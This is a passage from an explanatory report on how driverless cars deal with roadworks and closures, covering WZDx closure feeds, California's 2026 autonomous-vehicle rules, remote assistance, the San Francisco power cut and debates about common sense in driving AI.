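Generating an explanation slows each decision. On a powerful NVIDIA graphics card, Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds per decision with a 40-token explanation and 29 without one. A car at 65 mph travels about 2 metres in the extra 70 milliseconds. At the same rate of token generation, a 400-token explanation would take 0.7 seconds, in which the car would travel about 20 metres.

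The delay is therefore tolerable if the text is short and the processor is fast. Other systems can be much slower, such as SimLingo, which took 727 milliseconds per decision in the work-zone simulations. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) identifies reasoning as the main bottleneck, followed by path generation.

NVIDIA has already shortened the second stage. Writing the path as a series of tokens, like text, would have raised Alpamayo-R1's total time to 312 milliseconds. NVIDIA also proposes using Alpamayo 2 Super as a teacher for smaller models that run in the car. *Alpamayo-R1* suggests that a future system could save time by writing explanations only in ambiguous or dangerous situations. At roadworks, however, the car would first have to recognise that the situation was unusual.

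Waymo runs a fast encoder, which combines camera, lidar and radar data, alongside a slower vision-language model for complex scenes (*Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving*, 2025). Waymo trained the vision-language model using Google's Gemini and then on its own driving data. Waymo's 2026 slides show both components feeding a "world decoder", which outputs driving actions and predictions of what other road users will do. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* attributes the fast encoder to the need to save milliseconds.

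Waymo illustrates the slower component with a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The fast encoder can locate the vehicle and the free space around it, but the slower component's general knowledge about fire gives a reason to keep away. The same division could help in a work zone, where the fast encoder would track each cone and the slower component would infer that together the cones close the lane.

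Vanhoucke's talk on Waymo's research, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, also showed a vision-language model answering whether a car could park at a particular spot at 4 p.m. on a Wednesday. Reading the hours of a reversible lane is a similar task, but one example does not show how reliable the model is.

The division between the reasoning model and the fast component works best when the car has time. Even a model that takes a second per analysis can analyse the scene more than 20 times between the first warning sign and the roadworks on a US freeway. If a worker steps out from behind a truck 30 metres ahead, the car would reach the worker in about a second, so the fast component has to respond without waiting for the model's explanation.

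Even a correct and timely warning from the slower vision-language component might not change the path, because the decoder may give it too little weight. Waymo described this design in December 2025, several months before its cars began entering freeway work zones. It has not disclosed what the component produced when the cars entered those zones, or whether that output affected their path.

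## Warning cars about closures in advance

A driving model can respond to cones only once they come into view. If the road agency publishes the closure in advance, the car can choose another route before it sets off or change lanes a mile early. Agencies often know about closures days ahead because their own staff or contractors plan them, as with the Phoenix ramp closures that Waymo's cars drove past in April 2026.

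### The Work Zone Data Exchange

The main US scheme for sharing this information is the Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx), a common format for data feeds about roadworks. State and local transport departments produce the feeds, and mapping companies and automated vehicles can read them. With a common format, a fleet that operates in ten states does not need a different program to read each state's closure data.

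The format has changed several times. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, version 3.0 appeared in September 2020. Version 4.0 added data from roadside devices and restrictions unrelated to roadworks, but it was not compatible with earlier versions. In 2025, the engineering association ITE published a successor, the Connected Work Zones standard, which fills gaps found by early users and was written with particular attention to automated vehicles. Colorado switched first, followed by Massachusetts and Illinois, so a fleet operating nationwide still has to support more than one format.

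### A sample record

OHGO's *Work Zone Documentation* lists fields in Ohio's public feed. The table combines some of them with fields from the national format to describe an invented closure, in which a crew plans to close the right-hand lane of a three-lane freeway from 9 p.m. on Tuesday 8 December 2026 until 5 a.m. the next day.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Road and direction | I-71, southbound | Northbound traffic is unaffected |
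| Start and end positions | Two pairs of coordinates | The closure is two miles long |
| Start date | 2026-12-09T02:00:00Z | 9 p.m. on Tuesday in Ohio |
| End date | 2026-12-09T10:00:00Z | 5 a.m. on Wednesday in Ohio |
| Vehicle impact | Some lanes closed | Traffic can still pass |
| Lanes | 1 open, 2 open, 3 closed | The right-hand lane is closed |
| Restrictions | No trucks | A driverless truck needs another route, but a taxi does not |
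| Start date verified | False | Nobody has confirmed that work has begun |
| Start position verified | False | The position is not a GPS measurement from the site |
| Last updated | 2026-12-08T15:00:00Z | 10 a.m. on Tuesday in Ohio |

*Creating a WZDx Feed*, a guide for agencies, requires all times to be in UTC, which is five hours ahead of Ohio in winter. A fleet that read them as local time would expect a 9 p.m. closure to start at 2 a.m. and treat the lane as open for the first five hours of work. An agency that gives information about lanes must list every lane, numbered from the left. This makes some errors easy to find. For example, a record that lists three lanes must be wrong if the road has four.

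The "verified" fields show whether the record describes a plan or an actual work zone. *Schema Structure*, a guide to the format by the traffic technology company Rekor, explains that a verified start means a person or a device has confirmed that work has begun. A verified position comes from GPS equipment that measured where the work zone starts. Both fields are optional. In the sample both are false, so the record is only a plan, last updated eleven hours before the work.

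### From the record to a route

The fleet's software first matches the coordinates to its own map. It then has to estimate how reliable the times are. Since nobody has confirmed the start, it might treat the lane as possibly closed from 8 p.m. to 6 a.m.

If freeway work zones are outside the fleet's operational design domain, its cars have to take another route during those ten hours. If a trip takes 20 minutes by freeway and 27 on city streets, each affected passenger loses seven minutes. For those who travel in the two extra hours, the detour may be unnecessary.

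If the fleet is allowed to drive through work zones, the car can stay on the freeway, leave lane 3 a mile before the closure and slow down. At 65 mph, a mile gives it 55 seconds to prepare, whereas a car that first sees the closure at its stopping distance of 645 feet has about seven. An unverified position makes the warning less useful, because if the cones start half a mile earlier than recorded, the car loses 28 of its 55 seconds.

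The car also has to compare the record with the road. If it detects cones across lane 2, it should follow them even though the record lists that lane as open. If it detects no cones in lane 3, which the record lists as closed, the crew may be late or may have finished early, but the car may also have missed the cones. Staying out of the lane for two miles adds little delay. A sensible rule is therefore that a record can make the car more cautious than its sensors alone would, but never less.

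If a record disappears from the feed, the lane may have reopened or the agency's server may have failed. The guide suggests that agencies keep a completed record, with its verified start and end, in the feed for at least an hour or one refresh cycle, whichever is longer.

### Coverage and accuracy

U.S. DOT Volpe Center's *Enhanced Work Zone Data Exchange Program Improves Roadway Safety* (2026) counts 40 active work zone data feeds in June 2026. The centre, which runs the federal list of feeds, had added ten new or updated feeds since July 2025, including those from Idaho, Indiana, Michigan, Illinois and Oregon. The count includes feeds from local agencies, and a state's feed may contain only work on its own highways, so a water company digging up a city street may not appear in any of them.

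Much less is known about how often the records are late or wrong. The Volpe Center checks feeds for errors with an internal dashboard, but its announcement gives no error rate. U.S. DOT removes feeds that have been offline for a long time or are significantly out of date, according to its *Work Zone Data Feed Registry*. These checks can find a broken feed but may miss a wrong start time, because the record can look normal. Roadworks schedules can change overnight, unlike the hours of a reversible lane, which may stay the same for years.

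A feed that updates only once an hour can take almost an hour to show an urgent closure. Open Data Network's *Maricopa County Regional Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx) v1.1 Feed Sample* includes five update times from 2019, four of which fall within a minute after the hour. This suggests that the county, which contains Phoenix, updated its feed on a schedule rather than whenever a crew set up. Newer feeds may be faster.

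Researchers could measure the delays from a federal archive of feeds from 23 states, which covers parts of the period from October 2019 to August 2024. One version of the archive groups all updates about the same work zone, so they could compare the planned start with a start that someone later verified. This would probably overstate the feeds' accuracy, because agencies that verify their dates are likely to be more careful.

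Missing records and wrong records both leave cars unprepared. As a hypothetical example, suppose that the feeds contain 90 percent of closures and that 90 percent of those records have the right place, time and lanes. The fleet then has correct notice of 81 closures in every 100, and its cars have to deal with the other 19 by themselves.

### Cones and arrow boards that report their own position

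Agencies can use reports from the site instead of a work zone's planned time and place. The National Academies' *Data Integration, Sharing, and Management for Transportation Planning and Traffic Operations* (2025) describes smart cones, barrels and flagging batons. Manufacturers build in the electronics, or crews add them later. Workers can also check in with a phone app, and software can recognise work zones in dashcam images. These tools help agencies establish whether a work zone is active and exactly where it is.

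In the Ohio example, a worker might park an arrow board at the start of the taper and switch on its lamps at 8:40 p.m. The board finds its position by satellite and sends it over the mobile network, along with the direction of the arrow. The agency's server then changes the start time in the record to 8:40, replaces the estimated position with the board's and marks both as verified. Any fleet that reads the feed then receives the actual start time, which is 20 minutes earlier than planned.

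Information about workers is less certain. FHWA's *Work Zone Mobility and Safety Program* describes a part of the format that covers worker presence, including how confident the agency is that anyone is there. A phone left in a truck could make an empty site look occupied, and a worker who forgets to check in would be missing from the data. A car can reasonably slow down when the feed reports workers, but it should not treat a report of no workers as a reason to speed up.

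Devices can also give a fleet wrong information about lane closures. A freeway lane is about 3.7 metres wide, so a position error of four metres can put a cone in the wrong lane. An arrow board left on while a truck tows it back to the depot would report a work zone moving along the road. Software could filter out a moving board, but a board left on at the roadside after the crew has gone is harder to detect.

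The data also arrive with a delay. If a report takes one minute to pass from the device through the agency to the fleet, a car at 65 mph travels more than a mile in that time. Connected devices can therefore help a car several miles away change its route, but a car already close to the closure has to rely on its own sensors.

### Detecting that the map is out of date

Cars in a fleet can also find closures without help from the road agency, by checking whether lane lines and road edges are where their HD map shows them. A car that finds a difference can report it to a central server, along with the place and time.

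A small positioning error can look like a change to the road. If the car's estimate of its own position is half a metre too far to the left, every lane line seems to have moved half a metre. *RTMap* (2025), a method for building and updating maps from many drives, therefore includes deliberate positioning errors in its tests.

*RTMap* also measures accuracy separately for changed and unchanged places, then averages the two. A single overall figure would be misleading because most places have not changed. If 1 percent of places have changed, a detector that never reports a change is right 99 percent of the time, but its average over the two groups is only 50 percent.

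A detector with high average accuracy can still produce mostly false alarms when few places have changed. For example, a detector might be right 90 percent of the time at both changed and unchanged places. If the fleet passes 1,000 places, ten of which have changed, it will report nine real changes and 99 that did not happen, so only one report in twelve will be correct.

The fleet could wait until three cars in a row report a change at the same place. If their errors are independent, about seven of the ten real changes and one false one would pass this test. The fleet would also react more slowly, because with a car passing every ten minutes, the third report comes at least 20 minutes after the first. The errors may not be independent, since a long truck parked over the lane line all morning can mislead every car that passes.

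*CleanMAP* (2025) uses confidence to decide which vehicles' local maps to merge into the shared map, and its examples include shifted and new lanes. But *SceneEdited* (2025) points out that detecting a difference is not enough to update a map. An image-based detector may mark only a rough area or place the change slightly wrong, and the map still needs the new geometry.

The changes in *RTMap*'s test data mainly involve lane layout, road edges and pedestrian crossings. A detector could do well on these and still miss a temporary closure, such as a coned-off lane, because the paint and kerbs still match the map.

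A fleet can respond to a one-night closure without a finished map. It can use the first report to slow down the next car, then wait for confirmation before rerouting every car. Waymo's 2020 account of its mapping includes fleet-wide alerts of this kind. The warning also needs an expiry time, because if every car avoids the street, none will discover that it has reopened.

### California's 2026 rules

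In California, emergency officials can now send a road closure directly to an autonomous fleet. Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, created this power, and the California DMV announced the detailed rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The provisions on geofencing, response times and police notices apply from 1 July 2026.

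The California DMV's rules, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an "emergency geofencing message" that identifies an area on the map. Within two minutes of receiving one, the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area. An official specifies how long the direction stays in force and can extend it.

The company has two minutes to send its instruction, but the rule sets no deadline for the last car to leave the area. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* instead describes the two minutes as a deadline for getting the vehicle to detour or leave. A car at 35 mph covers more than a mile in that time, so it could enter the area before the instruction reaches it.

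An earlier California DMV draft would have banned driverless cars from operating in the area until the agency that sent the message reopened it. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department changed the definition after commenters objected that this went beyond the law. The department's April announcement still describes the stricter version, in which cars may not enter and any already inside must leave. It also says the department may restrict or suspend a company's permit for violations.

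This power has limited use at ordinary roadworks. Only an emergency response official can send the message, so a contractor resurfacing a road cannot. A fire officer at a burst main presumably could, if the connection already exists. After an official gives notice that they want to use the system, the manufacturer has 30 business days to provide the necessary information, which is too long for an emergency that has already begun.

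The manufacturer must also staff a dedicated emergency telephone line whenever its cars are on public roads, and answer within 30 seconds, whether officials call that line or use the voice link at the vehicle. The person who answers must understand the car's situation. The company's staff must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

Police officers can issue the manufacturer a "Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance" for driving errors. The notice records the alleged violation, its time and place, the number plate and confirmation that the car was driving itself. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as a priority because the driving appeared to put someone at risk of injury. A company that misses the deadline may have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked, according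 to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance* (2026).

The law does not set a specific fine for these notices. Carnegie Mellon safety researcher Koopman argued in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a few hundred dollars would mean little to a large company and that what matters is what happens afterwards. A later law, SB 1246, allows fines of up to $10,000 from 2028 when a driverless car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to International Business Times UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

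The notices may be more useful as a source of evidence. The DMV can ask for the car's braking and steering commands and for camera footage showing which objects the software was tracking. If a car drove through a row of cones, this footage could show whether the software had detected them, but not necessarily why the car drove through them.

The rules also require a manufacturer to certify that it has a process for continually updating maps as the physical environment changes. The process must consider "reliable public information, when appropriate". A state's work zone feed seems to fit that description, but the provision does not name such feeds or require companies to use them.

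### Closures without a correct entry

Suppose a water main bursts at 3 p.m., causing an unplanned closure. A crew sets out cones at 3:25, a dispatcher enters the closure at 3:40 and the feed refreshes at 4. A fleet that relied on the feed would treat the street as open for the first hour. A geofencing message could warn the fleet sooner, but only if an official had time to send one. Map-change detection could warn later cars after the first car had reached the water.

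Some crews never publish a record of their work. A utility team that lifts a manhole cover for 20 minutes may finish before anyone could publish one. Connected cones would help, but the smallest and shortest jobs are probably the least likely to justify the equipment.

A planned closure can also move, and an outdated record may then be worse than none. For example, a feed may still list one freeway exit as closed after the crew has moved its work to the next exit. A fleet that relies on the feed would then divert its cars from the open exit to the closed one.

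## Unannounced closures and help from remote staff

If a closure is missing from every data feed, a driverless car has to detect it when it gets there. The car can slow down to give its sensors more time, then look for another route. Sometimes there is no permitted route. In San Francisco in 2024, seven Waymo cars met a closed road, and the only way around it was a freeway they could not yet use. In that situation, a car can ask a person for help or stop.

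A person can often work out within seconds why a strange row of cones is there. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, gives an unusual road closure as an example of a situation that benefits from human judgement (Aurora, 2026). It was answering Senator Edward Markey, who asked seven companies in February 2026 how their remote staff work.

### From a question to an answer

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site where the cones form an unusual pattern and the car needs to confirm which lane they close. Waymo described the steps there and in its letter to Markey:

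1. The car sends a request, and Waymo's system assigns it to a free agent with training for that type of question.
2. The agent watches live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D view of what the car has detected. The agent can also rewind the video to see how the situation developed.
3. The agent answers, for example by marking a lane as closed. In harder cases, the agent can ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path. On one blocked, narrow street, an agent guided a car onto a private driveway, which Waymo's cars normally avoid, to make room for a truck.
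4. The car checks the answer against its sensor data, then follows, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car puts off a suggested move because a cyclist is about to enter its path.

The car stays in control throughout a request for remote help, so it brakes for a pedestrian without input from an agent. It also keeps trying to resolve the situation itself, and according to Waymo, the cars succeed before an agent replies in the vast majority of requests.

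A car can catch some of a remote agent's mistakes more easily than others. It can detect a cyclist in a suggested path, but if it requested help because it could not tell which lane the cones close, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a comparable failure, in which a Waymo illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information.

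Waymo says its remote staff answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average. Very little of that time is transmission delay. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the typical delay as about 150 milliseconds each way for US staff and 250 for staff abroad. Markey's office treats the longer delay for staff abroad as a safety risk, but for a question about cones, the time the agent takes to study the scene matters much more. If an answer takes ten seconds, a car at 65 mph travels about 950 feet, well beyond the 645 feet it needs to stop. On a freeway, remote staff can therefore answer a question about a closure in time only if the car slows down early.

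### When nobody answers

The companies gave Markey different accounts of what their staff can do and what happens without them.

| Company | Can staff drive the car remotely? | What the car does without help |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |
| Zoox | No | Can pull over by itself |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Not disclosed |
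| Waymo | No, but a tool lets them prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph | Finds a place to pull over if it loses the connection |

Waymo had never used its 2 mph tool outside training when it wrote the letter in February 2026.

A car that has lost its connection has no reason to keep waiting for remote staff, but one whose request is in a queue may get an answer in the next second. Aurora's fallback covers any failure to respond, whereas Waymo's cars waited for answers when much of San Francisco lost power.

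### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic signals went dark. Drivers must treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, so the rules changed at many junctions at once, with no signs or flaggers to alert drivers.

Waymo had designed its cars to follow that rule. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but they sometimes sent staff requests to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution the company had kept from its early deployment. The outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests.

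Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless passenger services. The first signals failed around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble until about 5 p.m., when confirmation requests rose far above normal. Replies slowed, and some cars waited for them at junctions without working signals. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. It did not explain why requests surged five hours into the outage. The sun set just before 5 p.m., so darkness may have made the junctions harder for the cars to interpret.

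Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA. SFCTA also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably the number of stops, not cars.

The main failure was therefore in the confirmation procedure. The cars usually recognised the dark signals and had the right rule for them, but the procedure made some wait for remote staff who could not answer in time. Tesla (2026), a competitor, pointed out that its cars in the city completed every ride that day, but those cars had human drivers and so did not depend on remote staff.

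SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the city's transport agency filed jointly with its emergency services, describes the effects on the street. The city identified 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Three of them affected the fire department:

- At about 2:20 p.m., the first crew at the substation fire had to move a Waymo to make room for other units.
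- An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. met a stalled Waymo, which delayed its arrival by 40 minutes.
- A Waymo blocked a fire unit on its way to a burning building near Grant Avenue. A dispatcher who called Waymo was still on hold at 5:53 p.m., 21 minutes after the city first told operators to avoid the area.

City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times that afternoon and evening. The calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one took 53 minutes. The line was supposed to help when a car could not free itself, but the surge had slowed it too.

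Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides, because a suspension does not clear cars already stuck. SFMTA cautions that its records cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage.

### How a rare question overwhelms the staff

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. This can work because few cars need help at the same time. None of the seven companies told Markey how often their cars get help, so the following example uses invented numbers.

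Suppose 800 cars serve a city, and 20 agents can answer questions about traffic signals. Each answer takes 30 seconds, so together the agents can answer 40 questions a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends a question about once every 100 minutes. That makes eight questions a minute, a fifth of the agents' capacity, so the cars hardly have to wait for an agent.

Then the power fails, and each car requests help after every ten minutes of driving. At first, the fleet sends 80 requests a minute, twice as many as the agents can answer. Within ten minutes, about 250 cars are standing still.

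The queue eventually stops growing because a waiting car sends no new requests. If staff answer 40 requests a minute from 800 cars, each car gets an answer every 20 minutes. It therefore drives for ten minutes and waits for ten, so half the fleet is stationary at any moment.

Each car needs help ten times as often as usual, but its wait grows about twentyfold, from about 30 seconds to ten minutes. Doubling the number of agents or halving the number of questions would bring the wait down to roughly a minute. An operator can also take cars off the road early. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary.

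The real queue can be worse, because a car may get an answer from remote staff and still be stuck behind another stalled car. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that robotaxis blocked one another during the outage. Staff may need to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

An earthquake or a flood could cause such a surge by closing many streets at once. A single coned-off lane is unlikely to do so, because it affects only the cars on one street.

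### Changes after the power cut

Waymo has since added an alert for staff when requests from cars about dead signals suddenly increase. This could save time, since 55 minutes passed between the start of the surge and the suspension of rides. Staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests for confirmation.

The disadvantage is that one decision now affects every car in the region. During the outage, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions. A car that crosses dark junctions with less hesitation must still detect an officer and obey their signals. Waymo later issued a recall over its cars' weakness in responding to hand signals.

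At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption. It told supervisors that it had increased training for its emergency-line staff and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first, SFCTA reported. It declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond. Without that information, outsiders cannot judge how much better the company would cope with another outage.

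The emergency line had also failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response, according to SFMTA. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

### Driverless cars at emergency scenes

A fire or a shooting can close a street without notice, before anyone has time to set out cones. If crews use tape, it poses the same problem for a car as a row of cones.

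According to Tandon and colleagues, San Francisco's transport agency had reported by 2023 that driverless cars blocked fire stations, intruded on emergency scenes and behaved unpredictably near crews. At a California legislative hearing in April 2024, participants described cars that had driven through emergency scenes and into downed wires.

In Austin, Texas, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting early on 1 March 2026. The car was picking up a passenger nearby and had stopped sideways across the road during a U-turn. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reconstructs what followed from a bystander's video. About 30 seconds into the video, a police officer arrived and scanned a code on the car to contact Waymo. He took about 30 seconds to get in, and nearly a minute more to switch off the automated driving and move the car into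 a parking garage.

Waymo said the episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance looked for another route, and police reported no serious consequences. Waymo's remote staff could talk to the officer, but he had to move the car himself.

San Francisco firefighters follow a similar sequence, and each step takes someone away from the emergency. They first try to direct the car with hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If remote staff cannot move the car, a firefighter may have to drive it away.

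In July 2026, NHTSA described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders, including by driving into active emergency scenes. It called on developers to focus on fixing the problem immediately. In its letter to them, NHTSA wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and called the inability to respond appropriately a functional insufficiency. Four months later, a Waymo tried to pass the police traffic break on Interstate 280.

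EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas will require licences and emergency response plans for driverless fleets. In San Francisco, a city supervisor has called for fines on companies whose cars get in the way of emergency responders, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026).

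### When stopping causes harm

*When Stopping Fails*, a June 2026 survey by Tandon and colleagues, argues that stopping in a minimal risk condition reduces the risk of a collision but relies on everyone else being able to adapt to a stationary vehicle. At an emergency scene, they may not be able to. The stopped car can delay an ambulance and create more work for police or firefighters.

The survey lists 11 publicised incidents or types of incident, which fall into four groups.

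| What happened | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles obstructed general traffic | 4 | About ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023 |
| Vehicles blocked emergency services | 3 | The Austin ambulance; a delivery robot in front of a fire engine |
| Cars moved when they should have stayed put or kept out | 3 | A car drove away from police during a stop |
| A car dragged a pedestrian | 1 | A human driver had hit the person first |

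The first two groups support the argument well. One entry describes cars that pulled over in severe weather in Austin but still partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. Stopping on a ramp can be unsafe even when stopping on an empty shoulder would be safe.

The other four entries are weaker support because the cars in them kept driving when they should not have. In the main text, Tandon and colleagues blame the pedestrian's injuries partly on a sudden stop, but the car was still moving when it dragged the pedestrian. A developer who responded to the survey by making cars less likely to stop could make such cases worse.

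The collection also cannot show how often stopping causes harm. Five of the 11 entries come from the same legislative hearing, and one concerns a delivery robot rather than a car. News outlets report blocked ambulances but rarely report stops that prevented crashes, but many obstructions also never reach the news or the city's records. Tandon and colleagues aimed for a representative sample but acknowledge that theirs is small and that reporting is inconsistent.

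The paper also attributes each incident to failures in perception, planning or control without using the vehicles' logs. It attributes the Austin incident to perception and planning, but a bystander's video cannot show whether the car had detected the ambulance.

The survey recommends cars that can understand gestures, spoken instructions and human authority, and more help from remote staff. Remote driving could have cleared the road in Austin sooner, but in a citywide outage it could lengthen the queue of cars waiting for help, because driving a car out of a junction takes staff longer than confirming that a signal is dark.

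### The operators' defence

Operators reply that stopping prevents worse harm. Waymo told the commission that its cars wait for confirmation to avoid entering a junction inappropriately. This is a good reason for one car to wait a few seconds, but a much weaker one for a ten-minute stop, or for any stop in front of an ambulance.

They can also argue that obstructions are rare. Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week by February 2026, and its cars continued by themselves after most of their long stops in the power cut. Even in the 24 hours from that Saturday morning, the San Francisco fire department's dispatch records show only three cases of interference among 801 calls, or about one in 270.

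But the problem for emergency crews can grow even when the rate of obstructions per ride stays low. If a fleet gives twice as many rides at the same rate, it blocks twice as many ambulances. The people who need those ambulances are usually not the ones who benefit from the rides. Crash rates do not measure this problem, because a blocked ambulance does not count as a crash. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found that Waymo's cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving but also disrupt emergency responses.

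Better data on stops already exist, because companies have to report stops of two minutes or more to the commission. Waymo claims confidentiality for its regular reports, though it voluntarily released the December totals. SFMTA has asked the commission to publish the number, duration and location of such stops so that cities can use the data to plan for emergencies.

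## The argument over world knowledge

Remote staff can help a driverless car with a scene that its software cannot interpret. Researchers and companies disagree about how much of that understanding the software needs itself. There are four main views:

- Rare scenes need common sense, which systems that learn patterns lack.
- Cars need a learned model of how the world behaves, but language is the wrong basis for it.
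- More driving data, simulation and larger models will cover the rare cases.
- A car need not understand everything if its makers limit where it drives, give it good road data and have people ready to help.

### Common sense and the parade

Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus of New York University made the common-sense argument in 2015, in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that early progress is fast because a few common kinds of example make up most of the cases an AI system has to handle, and that progress then slows because the remaining cases belong to a vast number of rare kinds. One of their examples is a robot waiter that finds a dead cockroach in a wine glass. Hardly any text mentions this problem, so the robot has to infer what to do from more general knowledge.

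Marcus applied the argument to driving in a 2016 interview, which he quoted at length in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes* (2023). He argued that a driver who knows little about parades can still reason that there are a lot of people ahead and that it is best to stop and wait. A car might not recognise the crowd, because it doesn't resemble the individual pedestrians in its training data. In August 2023, just after a driverless car got stuck in wet concrete in San Francisco, Marcus thought nearly every word of the interview still applied. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also argued in a 2019 book that AI systems make strange mistakes because they lack common sense.

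Missy Cummings, an engineer who has advised NHTSA, made the slightly different argument in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023) that failures are very hard to predict because developers can't model every possibility. She wrote that a car may behave differently on the same road when the sun is at a different angle. This is a good reason to distrust trained systems, but a car confused by low sun needs more robust vision rather than an understanding of why crews close lanes.

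In 2026, the chief executive of Autobrains called common sense one of the biggest gaps in autonomous driving (Highways News, *Self-driving cars lack common sense, says Autobrains CEO*). His company sells driving software, so he has an interest in finding rival systems incomplete.

Some of the 2015 evidence is out of date. Google Translate then translated "The electrician is working" into German correctly. When the sentence added that the electrician had come to fix the telephone, the translation meant that the electrician was functioning properly, like a machine. Davis and Marcus concluded that word statistics were only a crude proxy for common sense. Language models now translate such sentences correctly without a separate commonsense reasoner, so systems that learn patterns can acquire at least some of the missing knowledge. The remaining argument is about how reliable they are in rare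 scenes.

Developers could also write common sense down as logical rules with exceptions, as *AUTO-DISCERN* (2021) does. Such a rule might be that a driver stops at a stop sign and then goes when the way is clear, unless a person is holding the sign. The paper reports that relatively few rules were enough for its driving tasks and that a developer can trace every decision to a rule. However, the system relies on a trained network to interpret the scene, so the exception for hand-held signs is useless if the network doesn't detect that someone is holding the sign.

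### Predicting the results of an action

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, also thinks that current systems lack common sense, but he has a specific proposal for supplying it, set out in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (February 2022). A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while driving systems need millions or billions of labelled examples. LeCun thinks this is because the teenager already has models of the world that indicate what is likely, plausible or impossible. For example, a new driver who has never driven on snow still knows that it is slippery.

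In his design, an encoder turns what the sensors detect into an abstract summary that leaves out unpredictable details, such as the positions of leaves. A world model uses this summary to predict a summary of what would follow from a possible action. The system searches for the action with the lowest predicted penalty. At a coned-off lane, it might compare braking behind a queue with driving between the cones, and reject the second because the model predicts that the car would end up among workers.

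LeCun has since left Meta and raised a reported $1 billion for AMI Labs, a company set up to build such models, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. In an April 2026 lecture, *World Models*, he asked where his Level 5 car was, one that can drive anywhere a person can, and told researchers interested in human-level AI not to work on large language models. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he argued that a pure language model needs training for every situation it may meet, and that there will always be a long tail of situations it wasn't trained for. He wants the search for a solution to take place in abstract summaries, not in words.

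The best evidence for this approach comes from robot arms. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reproduces the summary of a study of V-JEPA 2, a model of this type. After training on less than 62 hours of robot video, the model planned how arms in two laboratories should pick up and place objects, without any data from those laboratories. The result is encouraging for driving in unfamiliar places, but the task did not involve traffic rules.

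At roadworks, a car may drive through a gap between cones into an empty buffer space without hitting anything. The manoeuvre is still wrong because the crew has closed the lane and relies on drivers to keep out. A world model could learn this convention from video of drivers avoiding such lanes, but text states it directly. The teenager in LeCun's example has also read a driving handbook and listened to an instructor. The absence of Level 5 cars shows that nobody has solved the whole problem, but it doesn't show which ingredient is missing.

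The term "world model" also hides some agreement. Waymo used it in December 2025 for its foundation model, which predicts what other road users will do. But Waymo also trains its cars on artificial camera and lidar data, while LeCun explicitly said in his lecture that a world model should not be a simulator or a video generator.

### More miles, simulation and larger models

Waymo's approach to rare cases is a cycle of driving and retraining. As the company described it in December 2025, a "Critic" model flags poor driving in the fleet's records. Waymo then generates better alternatives, trains the driving model on them, tests the retrained model in simulation and releases it if it passes a safety review. In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* stated that this cycle allows a driverless system to "systematically address the long tail".

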